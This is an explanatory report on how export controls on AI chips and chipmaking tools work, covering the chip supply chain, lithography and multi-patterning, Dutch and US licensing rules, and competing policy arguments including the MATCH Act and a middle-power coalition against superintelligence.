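# How well regional export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools work

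## How AI chips are made and how their export is controlled

Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools require companies to get their government's permission before shipping certain processors, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or customers. States have long applied such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but only recently to AI hardware. The Netherlands has withheld its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, from China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls on tools.

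Export controls matter for AI because developers train and run large models on many thousands of specialised chips, and no country makes those chips alone. The chips' combined processing power is called compute. At several steps in production, only one, two or three firms in the world can do the work. Such a step is called a chokepoint, and a country whose firms hold one is a supplier state. People hope to use chokepoints for two purposes. The first is to slow AI development in a single country, in practice China. The second is for supplier states, above all the Netherlands, to hold AI back everywhere, including in the United States, without needing the largest AI states to join a treaty.

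### From design to server

Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI work, designs chips but owns no factories. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, and *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) describes the steps. The engineers first write out the chip's logic in a hardware language. One program translates that logic into standard circuit cells, and another places the cells and routes billions of wires between them, which takes two to three months of repeated attempts. Further programs check timing, power and compliance with the factory's manufacturing rules, of which there are more than 25,000 for a "3 nm" chip. Design takes 12 to 24 months, most of it spent on checking, because a mistake found after manufacture costs $50–100 million and delays the chip by six months to a year. Factories specify which checking programs their customers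 must use, so a designer cannot easily leave the three dominant EDA vendors.

The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan's TSMC is far ahead of the rest, and Counterpoint Research attributes its latest gains to its newest production lines and to growing packaging capacity. (Labels such as "7 nm" or "3 nm", which the industry calls nodes, mark generations of technology. They no longer give the length of anything on the chip.)

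In a chip factory, or fab, machines build chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, they deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch the pattern into the material, clean the surface and inspect the result. The Dutch company ASML leads in printing. Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan compete in deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, specialises in inspection. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, in which the US House Select Committee on the CCP investigated toolmakers' sales to China, these five companies account for most of the world's chipmaking equipment.

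The processor also needs memory beside it, and ordinary memory is too slow. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips, the type used for a computer's working memory, joined to the processor by a very wide channel. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while the capacity and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so a shortage of HBM can limit the output of useful AI chips even when processors are plentiful. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three HBM makers. China's CXMT is not among them, although it had 9% of the wider DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, according to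 The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

TSMC packages processors and HBM stacks together using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places them side by side on a densely wired layer of silicon. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the packages on boards, link them with fast connections and assemble the servers.

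| Step | Leading firms | Home countries | Share of the world market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (first two), Germany | Over 85% together | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Foundry, Q3 2026 | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, China | 75%, 6%, 5% | Counterpoint Research |
| Lithography | ASML (rivals: Nikon, Canon) | Netherlands (rivals: Japan) | About 83%; all of EUV, the most advanced type | House Select Committee on the CCP |
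| Chipmaking tools of all kinds | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Netherlands, United States (three), Japan | 80–85% together | House Select Committee on the CCP |
| HBM, Q2 2026 | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (first two), United States | 50%, 33%, 18% | Counterpoint Research |

Some of these shares depend on how the market is defined. TSMC's 75% is its share among firms that make chips to order, while Zeng expects 44% for 2026 under a broader definition of the foundry business. Both figures count AI processors together with the cheap controllers used in cars and washing machines, and TSMC's share of AI processors alone is higher than either.

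A company's revenue is also a poor guide to whether it holds a chokepoint. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts ASML's 2025 sales at $27.5 billion, only about a fifth of the $129 billion that Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) gives for world spending on wafer fab equipment. Yet a fab that loses access to ASML cannot buy equivalents of its most advanced machines elsewhere, while one that loses a supplier of etching machines may be able to find another.

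### How a lithography machine prints a layer

The lithography machine projects light through a mask, or reflects it off one. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The image lands on a wafer coated with photoresist, a film that hardens or softens where light strikes it. The fab washes away the soft parts, etches the material underneath, strips off the remaining resist and repeats the process for the next layer. A modern chip needs dozens of layers.

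How fine a pattern one exposure can print follows from a textbook formula:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ NA

The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a lithography machine can print is k times the wavelength of its light, divided by NA. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and put a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and with the standard NA of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nm. No fab quite reaches either limit in production, but chipmakers want EUV because its limit is less than a third of immersion DUV's.

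Light of that short wavelength is hard to produce and steer. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan's study of US-Dutch bargaining over ASML's exports, describes how a laser strikes droplets of tin, twice each, 50,000 times a second, and heats them to about 220,000 °C. Air and glass absorb the resulting light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. The Dutch chokepoint therefore depends on others in Germany and the United States. Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source with the German laser-maker Trumpf, and Germany's Zeiss is the only source of the mirrors. ASML wrote in its annual report, quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, that without Zeiss "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business."

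### Doing without EUV, and what it costs

A fab that has only immersion machines can still make patterns finer than 36 nm by multi-patterning. Suppose a layer needs lines that repeat every 40 nm, a half-pitch of 20 nm. A single immersion exposure cannot print that, but the fab can put every other line on one mask and the rest on a second. The lines on each mask then repeat every 80 nm, a half-pitch of 40 nm, which immersion can print. In another version, the fab prints half the lines, deposits a film along their sides and etches away the originals, leaving two thin lines for every one printed. This relies heavily on deposition and etching tools. Dutch officials raised this with Washington, and Dylan reports their longstanding concern that American machines of these types were helping Chinese fabs make up for the EUV machines they could not buy.

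Dylan puts the commercial range of immersion DUV at the 40 nm to 7 nm nodes, with EUV taking over at 5 nm and below. Cost sets that boundary more than physics does, since a fab can split a layer into three or four exposures. The most obvious extra cost is machine time. A layer that needs two exposures occupies the scanner about twice as long, so the same output takes more scanners. It also takes more masks, etching and deposition.

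Multi-patterning also requires accurate alignment. Overlay is how precisely a machine aligns one pattern with the last, measured in nanometres, and lower is better. In the example above, the gaps between lines should all be 20 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 2 nm off, they alternate between 18 and 22 nm, and with finer lines or larger errors, neighbouring wires touch. Overlay therefore limits how far a machine can take multi-patterning, which is why legal thresholds for lithography exports use it.

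Then there is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Each extra step is another chance to introduce a defect. A simple model treats defects as scattered at random, which gives

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. Take an AI processor of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the chips work. Double the defects and only 20% do. A phone-sized chip of 1 square centimetre would go from 90% to 82%. So the penalty for doing without EUV falls much harder on large AI processors than on the phone chips by which outsiders often judge a fab's progress. Designers can soften it by switching off faulty sections, or by joining two smaller pieces of silicon in one package; Del Sozzo and colleagues note that smaller pieces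 generally give better yields, and Nvidia took up the multi-piece approach with its 2024 Blackwell generation. Even so, a country that relies on multi-patterning pays for each working AI chip with more wafers and more machine hours.

### What an export control consists of

Export controls rely on a control list, which describes goods by their technical characteristics. The US list has ten categories with five product groups in each. AI chips and lithography machines both fall under electronics, the chips as finished items and the machines as production equipment. Depending on the destination, the law may require the exporter of a listed good to apply for a licence before shipping. The application gives the specifications, the quantity, the buyer's name and usually the buyer's signed commitment about how the good will be used. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),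 part of the Commerce Department, can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends largely on the policy BIS applies to those applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant shows why its case is an exception. A more permissive policy can make the same requirement a formality. The standard example is SMIC, China's largest foundry. In 2020, BIS put it on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations whose purchases need special permission. But the House Select Committee on the CCP found that BIS applied a permissive licensing policy to the listing, and BIS went on to license exports of chipmaking tools to the company.

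The Entity List is an end-user rule, which depends on who the buyer is, while an end-use rule depends on what the buyer will do. For example, an etching machine may not need a licence if it is sold to a fab that makes chips for cars, but may need one if the fab makes advanced processors. For logic chips, US rules define "advanced" as the 16/14 nm node or finer. End-use rules can also cover labour, and Americans need a licence even to service machines already installed in the restricted fabs.

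Other controls apply to every buyer in a country. Those the US applies to China cover more than three dozen types of tool that fabs use only for advanced production. They do not cover tools that can make both older and advanced chips, so the US relies on end-user and end-use rules to restrict those. The House Select Committee on the CCP considers this inadequate because a Chinese firm can lawfully buy tools that its listed partner cannot. The committee was set up to counter Beijing, though its sales figures came from the toolmakers. Washington also claims jurisdiction over some equipment that allies make, which matters a great deal to the Netherlands.

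### Chips now, tools later

A control on finished chips limits what a country can buy from the next shipment onward, and the size of the effect depends on where the regulator sets the threshold. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the chips that US rules restrict with those that companies may sell freely. They estimated a 23.6-fold gap in performance per chip, which a recently proposed policy change could shrink to 3.54-fold. A buyer can make up part of the gap by using more of the weaker chips, although this takes more electricity and networking, so the per-chip gap does not measure how far behind a country's AI is.

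A control on chipmaking tools limits what a country can make later, because factories can keep running the machines they already have and buyers who see a rule coming can stock up. Dylan reports that China's share of ASML's sales of immersion lithography machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023, while the Dutch controls were pending. The shortage of tools appears years later, when a factory wants to expand or move to a more advanced process. It can come sooner if the control also covers spare parts and maintenance, since factories depend on the toolmakers for both.

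The two kinds of control also affect each other. If a government blocks chips but allows tool exports, Chinese AI companies have a reason to buy at home and Chinese fabs have the means to supply them. If it blocks tools but allows chip exports, Chinese developers can get compute for now, but China stays dependent on imports that the exporting country can cut off. HBM falls between the two. It is a finished product, but withholding it limits, within months, how many AI processors a country can complete in its own factories.

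### Slowing one country and restraining all of them

Nearly all the experience with these controls concerns China, and success there would not prove that the same chokepoints could restrain AI in general.

An export control meant to slow one country succeeds if that country falls behind, whatever happens to the world's total stock of compute. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said that if China were shut out of growth, "the fabs would be built somewhere else," a remark the House Select Committee on the CCP cites to reassure toolmakers about lost sales. If he was right, a control could work perfectly against China and leave worldwide chip production almost unchanged, which would be a failure for anyone who wants less AI development overall.

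The politics differ too. The United States backs the controls on China, and the former officials Dylan interviewed supported the view that the Dutch would not have restricted immersion machines when they did without American pressure. A supplier state that tried to restrain the United States would face American pressure against its controls, and the United States itself supplies design software, etching tools and the light source in ASML's EUV machines.

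China has never received an EUV machine, whereas American AI companies buy from foundries that already run them. Withholding new machines from those foundries would slow the growth of their output but leave existing capacity in place. Taiwan and South Korea, whose own industries depend on the machines, would also have to accept the loss or join in, while controls on China require them only to give up one customer.

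Leaks in the controls on China are also weak evidence that a worldwide restriction would leak as badly. A Chinese firm that gets restricted chips through an intermediary in a third country relies on an open market there, and a worldwide restriction would leave much less of that market to buy from.

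## Four views of what these controls can achieve

American lawmakers want to tighten the controls on China, toolmakers warn that broad bans will create Chinese competitors, and European governments want to set their own export policy. A smaller group wants supplier states to restrain dangerous AI development everywhere. Few people on any side argue formally, but writing each position as premises and a conclusion makes it easier to see what a critic would have to deny.

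### Tighter controls that every ally applies

The main proposal for tighter controls is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a US bill that would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking tools before the US extends its own rules to their products. Senators from both parties announced it in April 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs it and two bills on chips, described the aim: "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China."

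The supporters' case runs as follows.

1. Leading AI models need very large amounts of compute, and compute is the main advantage the United States has over China.
2. China cannot make enough advanced chips without foreign tools, and cannot yet build those tools itself.
3. Chinese fabs get round the present rules by buying from whichever ally is more permissive, or through front companies.
4. Allies will not close those gaps in time unless Washington sets a deadline and is ready to act alone.

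The conclusion is that the United States and its allies should keep advanced chips and the most important chipmaking tools out of all of China, and that Washington should impose the tool controls on its own if its allies do not.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire defends the controls on the basis of compute. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was responding to President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. He grants that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. This helps his argument, because if the United States leads only in hardware, selling China hardware gives away the whole lead. He adds that the compute used to train a leading model has grown about fourfold a year, so a country whose chip output grows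 more slowly will fall further short of compute even as it makes more chips. The administration had justified the H200 sales partly by pointing to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, as a rising competitor, but McGuire thinks Huawei's difficulties are "evidence that the controls are working."

In *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Andy Kim says that besides blocking chips, the United States must "ensure that China does not gain the means to produce these technologies itself." Senator Pete Ricketts, his co-sponsor, describes the current tool controls in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) as "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies." A ban on sales to all of China would remove that problem, since it would no longer matter which Chinese company was really buying.

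Allies' controls differ partly because their officials treat export license applications differently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America’s AI Export Control* (2026) contrasts the American presumption of denial for China with the Dutch practice of judging each case. As a result, Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell and service some machines that American companies cannot. The Foundation, a Washington think tank, considers even a temporary mismatch harmful because Chinese buyers stockpile while the slower governments catch up.

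The most contested premise is that allies must be threatened before they will cooperate. Samuel Hammond, the Foundation's chief economist, says the bill would "turn a theoretical chokepoint into a real one." Someone who doubts this premise could still want every ally to adopt the same strict rules.

Ricketts also complains that the present arrangement "puts American companies last," since foreign competitors take the sales that American companies have to refuse. That is a separate argument, and a weaker one for this purpose, because Washington could remove that disadvantage just as well by loosening its own rules.

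### The argument that broad bans backfire

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, accepts that governments should protect the most advanced technology but objects to cutting China off from the rest. In a remark to Reuters, quoted by the Chinese state-run Global Times, he compared China to a person left in a desert without food and asked how long that person would take to grow a garden: "It's a matter of survival." According to Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China*, he told the Financial Times that excessive restriction creates desperation, which could drive Chinese companies to develop their own technology faster and become strong competitors.

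In premises:

1. Chinese fabs buy foreign tools when they can, because those tools are better and have already proved themselves in production. Chinese toolmakers therefore struggle to find customers.
2. A broad ban removes the foreign competition. Chinese toolmakers then have buyers with nowhere else to go, whose orders pay for development and whose fabs provide the practical experience the toolmakers lack.
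3. With that market behind them, Chinese toolmakers will replace the banned machines soon enough to matter.
4. Foreign toolmakers meanwhile lose sales that would have paid for research, and their governments can no longer threaten a cut-off.

Conclusion: governments should withhold only the most advanced machines and go on selling older ones.

To support the claim about customers, Fouquet says that ASML has held close to 100% of the Chinese market for nearly 30 years, as quoted by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026). He argues that selling older machines keeps China a generation behind and dependent on Western equipment. In October, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, applied the same reasoning to the MATCH Act, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). The argument may still be right, but both men have a commercial reason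 to make it, because ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

An article in the Hindustan Times adds that Chinese sales help fund the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. It also says that if servicing were banned, ASML's machines in China might pass to a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. But the article supports ASML only in part, because it accepts that older machines are a slow and costly way to make advanced chips.

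Chinese scholars tend to make a more modest claim. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Global Times, "You may be able to contain China for a time, but not forever." A supporter of tighter controls could agree and reply that containing China for a few years is the goal. Chinese officials mostly object on other grounds. China's commerce ministry, 观察者网 reports, accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security and warns of damage to global supply chains. Beijing would have little reason to fight a broad ban that only helped China, so the official objections are consistent with the backfire argument only if a ban would hurt China first and help it later.

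The argument also assumes that Chinese fabs will keep buying foreign tools if governments let them. In *New Momentum, Old Problems*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter describe a December 2025 Chinese rule requiring fabs to source at least half of their equipment at home. A supporter of the MATCH Act can reply that Beijing is creating the protected market itself, so continued sales would only help Chinese fabs through the transition. Benson and Linafelter instead want the United States to export more critical technology to China while China still needs it, arguing that each reduction in sales leaves Washington with less leverage.

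### Narrow controls that allies agree on

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act on grounds of sovereignty and because of the risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Neither the Dutch government nor the European Commission opposes export controls in general. Global Times quoted Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, as saying that Europe shares the goal of preventing the misuse of dangerous technology but that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

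Their position, together with the reasoning Benson and Linafelter supply, comes to this:

1. Some machines pose a real security risk, and governments should restrict them.
2. The same type of machine can make car chips in one fab and AI processors in another. Officials who examine each sale can stop the dangerous ones and let the others go ahead.
3. A supplier state has to write a control into its own law and enforce it, and it will do that reliably only if its government and parliament have consented.
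4. When Washington imposes a control, the supplier state faces Chinese retaliation for a decision it did not make, and later agreements become harder to reach.

Conclusion: supplier states should license exports case by case and negotiate common rules with their allies.

The two CSIS analysts stress the practical obstacles to getting allies' consent. They argue that new Dutch or Japanese controls would need slow legislative work, and that BIS, the American licensing agency, has lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier deals. As an example of retaliation, they point to Nexperia, a maker of simple chips. After the Dutch government took control of the company in 2025, China's response disrupted supply chains as far away as Honda's factories in Mexico.

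A licensing procedure can be strict or lax, as the American approvals for SMIC showed. Dutch officials could examine each application for a particular machine and still refuse them all. Two governments with different procedures could therefore block the same sales.

The argument about gaps involves a similar confusion. Šefčovič says of Europe's controls that "there is no leakage," while the MATCH Act's sponsors say allied companies provide critical tools that American companies are not allowed to sell. They could both be right, because a machine that ASML ships to China with a valid Dutch licence has not leaked, though US officials may still see the sale as a gap.

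The weakness of insisting on agreement is that it gives every supplier a veto, including a government whose own companies profit from the sales.

### Restraining every country, the superpowers included

Neither MATCH Act supporters nor their European critics propose slowing US progress in AI, and they may also agree that the United States should keep its lead. Advocates of a binding agreement among middle powers (economically advanced states other than the United States and China) do propose slowing it. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, and they don't want to wait for the superpowers to join first.

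1. Superintelligence could cause human extinction, or give whoever builds it first permanent dominance over everyone else.
2. A middle power cannot win the race to build it. If it allies itself with a superpower instead, it has to hope that its ally keeps the technology under control and afterwards respects its sovereignty.
3. Middle powers acting together can withhold hardware that the superpowers need, and can close their markets to the superpowers' AI services.
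4. If they do so in unison, and raise the cost in steps announced beforehand, the superpowers will eventually prefer verified limits on AI to isolation.
5. They have to start early. A superpower that believes AI is about to give it a decisive advantage will put up with almost any economic loss.

Conclusion: middle powers should form a coalition now, restrict AI-related trade with countries outside it, and press the superpowers to accept the same limits.

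The plan lets the coalition go beyond withholding lithography machines to sanctions, full economic isolation and, in extreme cases, military force, because its advocates concede that trade pressure may fail if it comes late. They also expect that once enough countries have joined, either superpower could badly damage the other by joining too, leaving the last one outside to face the rest of the world alone. Unlike controls on China, the plan works best if the threat is credible enough that the coalition never has to withhold anything for long.

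The danger in the opening premise is the justification for economic costs on this scale. People who think that danger is remote will see an economic war with very little to gain, and even those who take it seriously may doubt that the United States or China would give in.

### Which positions fit together

A person can want strict, uniform controls and also want allies to agree to them. In a statement that Senator Pete Ricketts published, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology endorsed the MATCH Act as a way of "partnering with our allies first and imposing extraterritorial controls second." Feldgoise and the Dutch government disagree only when talks fail and Washington has to choose between a weaker rule that everyone accepts and a stronger one that it imposes.

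Supporters of negotiated controls often also believe that broad bans backfire. Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten says that restricting ASML's access to the world market too heavily would only speed up Chinese innovation, according to 观察者网. Benson and Linafelter also hold both positions.

The backfire argument can also support worldwide restraint. Someone might want ASML to keep selling to China now so that China stays dependent on its machines and a coalition can later threaten to withhold them. Banning sales to China alone would encourage it to build a substitute, which would remove that threat. But threatening every country would push the United States as well as China to replace the machines. Someone who accepts the backfire argument and still supports worldwide restraint therefore has to believe that the threat would work before the replacements were ready.

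Tighter controls on China and worldwide restraint involve some of the same measures but serve opposite goals. The MATCH Act's sponsors want to preserve the American lead, and a coalition that also restrained the United States would put that lead at risk.

Even the sharpest disagreement, over whether a broad ban weakens or strengthens China, may be about timing. A ban could reduce China's chip output for several years but lead to a formidable competitor later. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens in AI in the meantime.

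### How near superintelligence is

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 whether AI progress would accelerate towards superintelligence or "plateau for an extended period." If it accelerates, they argued, the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), a commentary published the following month, took up the same question but argued that a plateau was more likely.

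If superintelligence is a few years away and only the best chips can produce it, a delay of a few years lets American companies get there first and secure a permanent advantage, so controls are worth having even if they are expensive. If superintelligence is not close, the same delay gives the United States only a temporary lead, while American chip companies lose the top end of the world's largest market to Chinese competitors. In February 2026, Brookings judged that progress had reached a plateau and concluded that Trump was right to relax the rules on chips. The models released since then make the claim of a plateau hard to defend. The conditional argument still holds, and anyone who thinks superintelligence is near can use it to argue for strict controls.

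It leaves out some reasons for control that don't depend on superintelligence. The MATCH Act's sponsors worry about China's military modernisation, and McGuire wants to limit China's ability to run AI models at scale as well as to develop them. Even a five-year American lead could matter a lot for either purpose.

The argument also works differently for tools than for chips, because tool controls take years to have an effect. A ban on new lithography machines would make little difference if superintelligence were two years away. If it were 15 years away, the ban would have time to cause a shortage, but China would also have time to develop its own machines. Tool controls are therefore most valuable if superintelligence arrives in between, after the shortage begins but before China can make substitutes. Advocates of worldwide restraint face a similar problem, because a short timeline makes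 their case more urgent but leaves them less time to build a coalition.

### Where the positions differ on facts

| Question | Tighter, uniform controls | Broad bans backfire | Narrow, agreed controls | Restrain every country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do controls hold down China's output of advanced chips? | Yes, and more so once allies close the gaps | For a time, until Chinese tools catch up | Yes, if officials target the right sales | Yes, as they would in any country that relies on imports |
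| Would a broad ban speed up Chinese toolmaking? | Not much, since Beijing wants its own tools anyway | Yes, a great deal | Yes, more than narrow controls do | No firm prediction, but the plan fails if substitutes come early |
| Does less compute mean slower AI? | Yes, increasingly | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Yes, everywhere |
| What happens if Washington overrides its allies? | The gaps close | China replaces foreign tools sooner | Trust suffers and China retaliates against the supplier | No firm prediction |
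| Can supplier states change a superpower's course? | No firm prediction | Only while it still depends on their machines | No firm prediction | Yes, if enough states act together and early |

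## What the Dutch, EU and Asian rules cover

Dutch law requires a company to obtain a licence before exporting certain chipmaking machines, parts, software and know-how to any destination outside the European Union, but it doesn't ban the export of any machine. China has been unable to buy EUV machines because the Dutch government, after American lobbying, let ASML's licence for a Chinese customer lapse in 2019 and has not granted another. A minister can therefore tighten or relax Dutch policy towards one country without changing the law.

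In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that American officials were worried EUV technology had reached China despite the export controls. In July, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) that the authorities had no reason at that point to take enforcement action. He would not say what information, if any, Washington had shared.

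### How the Dutch list grew

EUV machines were already on the common EU control list. The Netherlands wrote its own rule for immersion machines, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch official gazette. From 1 September 2023, exporters needed a licence for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. The rule also covered several deposition tools and EUV pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off a mask. Officials expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year afterwards.

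A year later, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the requirement to machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. Reinette Klever, then trade minister, said such machines could also help make advanced chips with military uses. According to TRT World's *Netherlands is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines*, ASML said the affected models were the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It had already needed American permission to export them and would now apply to the Dutch government instead. ASML called this a technical change and kept its financial forecasts the same, so the extension seems to have affected who approves the exports more than what ASML could sell.

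The government published the 2023 rule two months before it took effect, but gave one day's notice in 2024.

On 1 April 2025 the list grew again, mostly with equipment used alongside lithography. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, instruments that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, more deposition and cleaning tools, and software that calculates mask patterns for DUV machines. It also covers upgrades that increase a controlled lithography machine's wafer throughput by at least 1%. These upgrades matter because multi-patterning takes up so much machine time. Making ten scanners 10% faster adds as much capacity as installing an eleventh.

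In November 2025 the machines at 1.50 nm or below moved from the Dutch list to the EU list, while those between 1.50 and 2.40 nm stayed under Dutch control alone (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025). In 2026 the government withdrew a general licence, NL900, that it no longer needed after that move (Staatscourant, 2026). Sjoerdsma described Dutch policy to parliament in May 2026 and mentioned no new threshold (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)*, 2026).

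| Machines | What the rule measures | Dutch licence needed | List, since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All EUV machines | Light of a shorter wavelength than 193 nm | Yes; none granted for China since 2019 | EU |
| Immersion DUV: NXT:2000i and later models | Resolution of 45 nm or less, overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Since 1 September 2023 | EU |
| Immersion DUV: NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Resolution of 45 nm or less, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Since 7 September 2024 | Dutch only |
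| Upgrades for the immersion machines above | At least 1% more wafers per hour | Since 1 April 2025 | Dutch only |
| Older immersion DUV | Overlay above 2.40 nm | No | None |
| Dry DUV and earlier types | Resolution coarser than 45 nm | No | None |

### Why the rule needs two measurements

Officials calculate a machine's resolution using the half-pitch formula with k at its minimum. This gives about 36 nm for immersion machines, well within the 45 nm limit. A dry machine uses the same light but has air between lens and wafer, which keeps its NA below 1. Dry machines reach an NA of about 0.93 at best, which gives a resolution of 52 nm, so none can meet the 45 nm limit.

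But resolution can't distinguish a new immersion machine from one built ten years earlier, because both use the same light and much the same optics. The newer machine is mainly faster and more accurate, so the rule also sets a limit on "dedicated chuck overlay", the alignment error when a machine prints a pattern on top of one it printed earlier. The error can be larger in production, where a fab may print successive layers on different machines.

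Any accuracy limit is somewhat arbitrary. A machine accurate to 1.6 nm is nearly as useful for multi-patterning as one accurate to 1.5 nm, yet until September 2024 only the more accurate one needed a Dutch licence. The 2.40 nm limit has the same weakness, but multi-patterning is harder to do well at that accuracy.

### How The Hague decides an application

The exporter applies to Dutch customs, which can ask for the sales contract as well as the usual details of the goods and the buyer. The trade minister, or an official acting for the minister, then decides.

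Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), a letter from the minister to the lower house of parliament, names three aims that guide each decision: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, avoiding unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. Officials weigh the risk to these aims based on the product, its capabilities, its user and its destination. They can attach conditions to a licence, and withdraw it if the exporter gave false information or if foreign or security policy requires it.

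In *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (Dassen and Klever, 2024), the minister told the MP Laurens Dassen (not ASML's Roger Dassen) that the government decides each case on security grounds, without considering the economic effects of granting or refusing the licence. The government does give economic interests some weight earlier, when it chooses which technologies to control, according to a letter in Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2024).

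An individual licence covers one transaction. A global licence lasts a year and covers a type of goods up to a set value, often for several customers, so the government does not examine every sale separately. In written answers to the Dutch current-affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025), the foreign ministry said that 41 companies held 55 global licences for China. Some global licences name no customers. In those cases, the exporter must do part of the checking itself, under a compliance programme that meets government standards, and may not supply military users.

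Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the system is. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that it had granted 740 licences for China in the five years to October 2025, but it would not say how many it had refused. The 740 licences cover all kinds of dual-use goods, and the ministry counts Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as part of China for this purpose, so some may be for machines that went to TSMC.

### What needs no Dutch licence

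Companies can freely export dry DUV machines, the oldest immersion machines and the parts made for them to China. Parts for controlled machines need a licence only if their makers designed them specially for such machines. The ministry reasons that even a part a machine needs to run may not be worth controlling if buyers can easily get it elsewhere.

Nieuwsuur found that in 2024 ASML had lawfully supplied uncontrolled parts to Chinese organisations linked to the defence industry. One of them, an institute belonging to the state electronics group CETC, received an item for adjusting a chip machine. Experts told the programme that the item was crucial. The Shenzhen International Quantum Academy received a whole DUV machine. That sale may not have needed a licence, because dry DUV machines don't require one, but Nieuwsuur concluded that the ministry must have licensed it because DUV machines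 are controlled. The ministry declined to discuss either case.

European law has a clause that might have covered such sales. It requires exporters to ask permission to sell unlisted goods that they know are meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but only as a political declaration. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that the clause requires a formal decision, such as one by the Council of the EU, and so does not apply to China. Exporters to China must report a suspected link to weapons of mass destruction. They don't have to report ordinary military use, although many do. The government can also require a licence for a particular transaction, and did so for some goods in 2023 without naming them.

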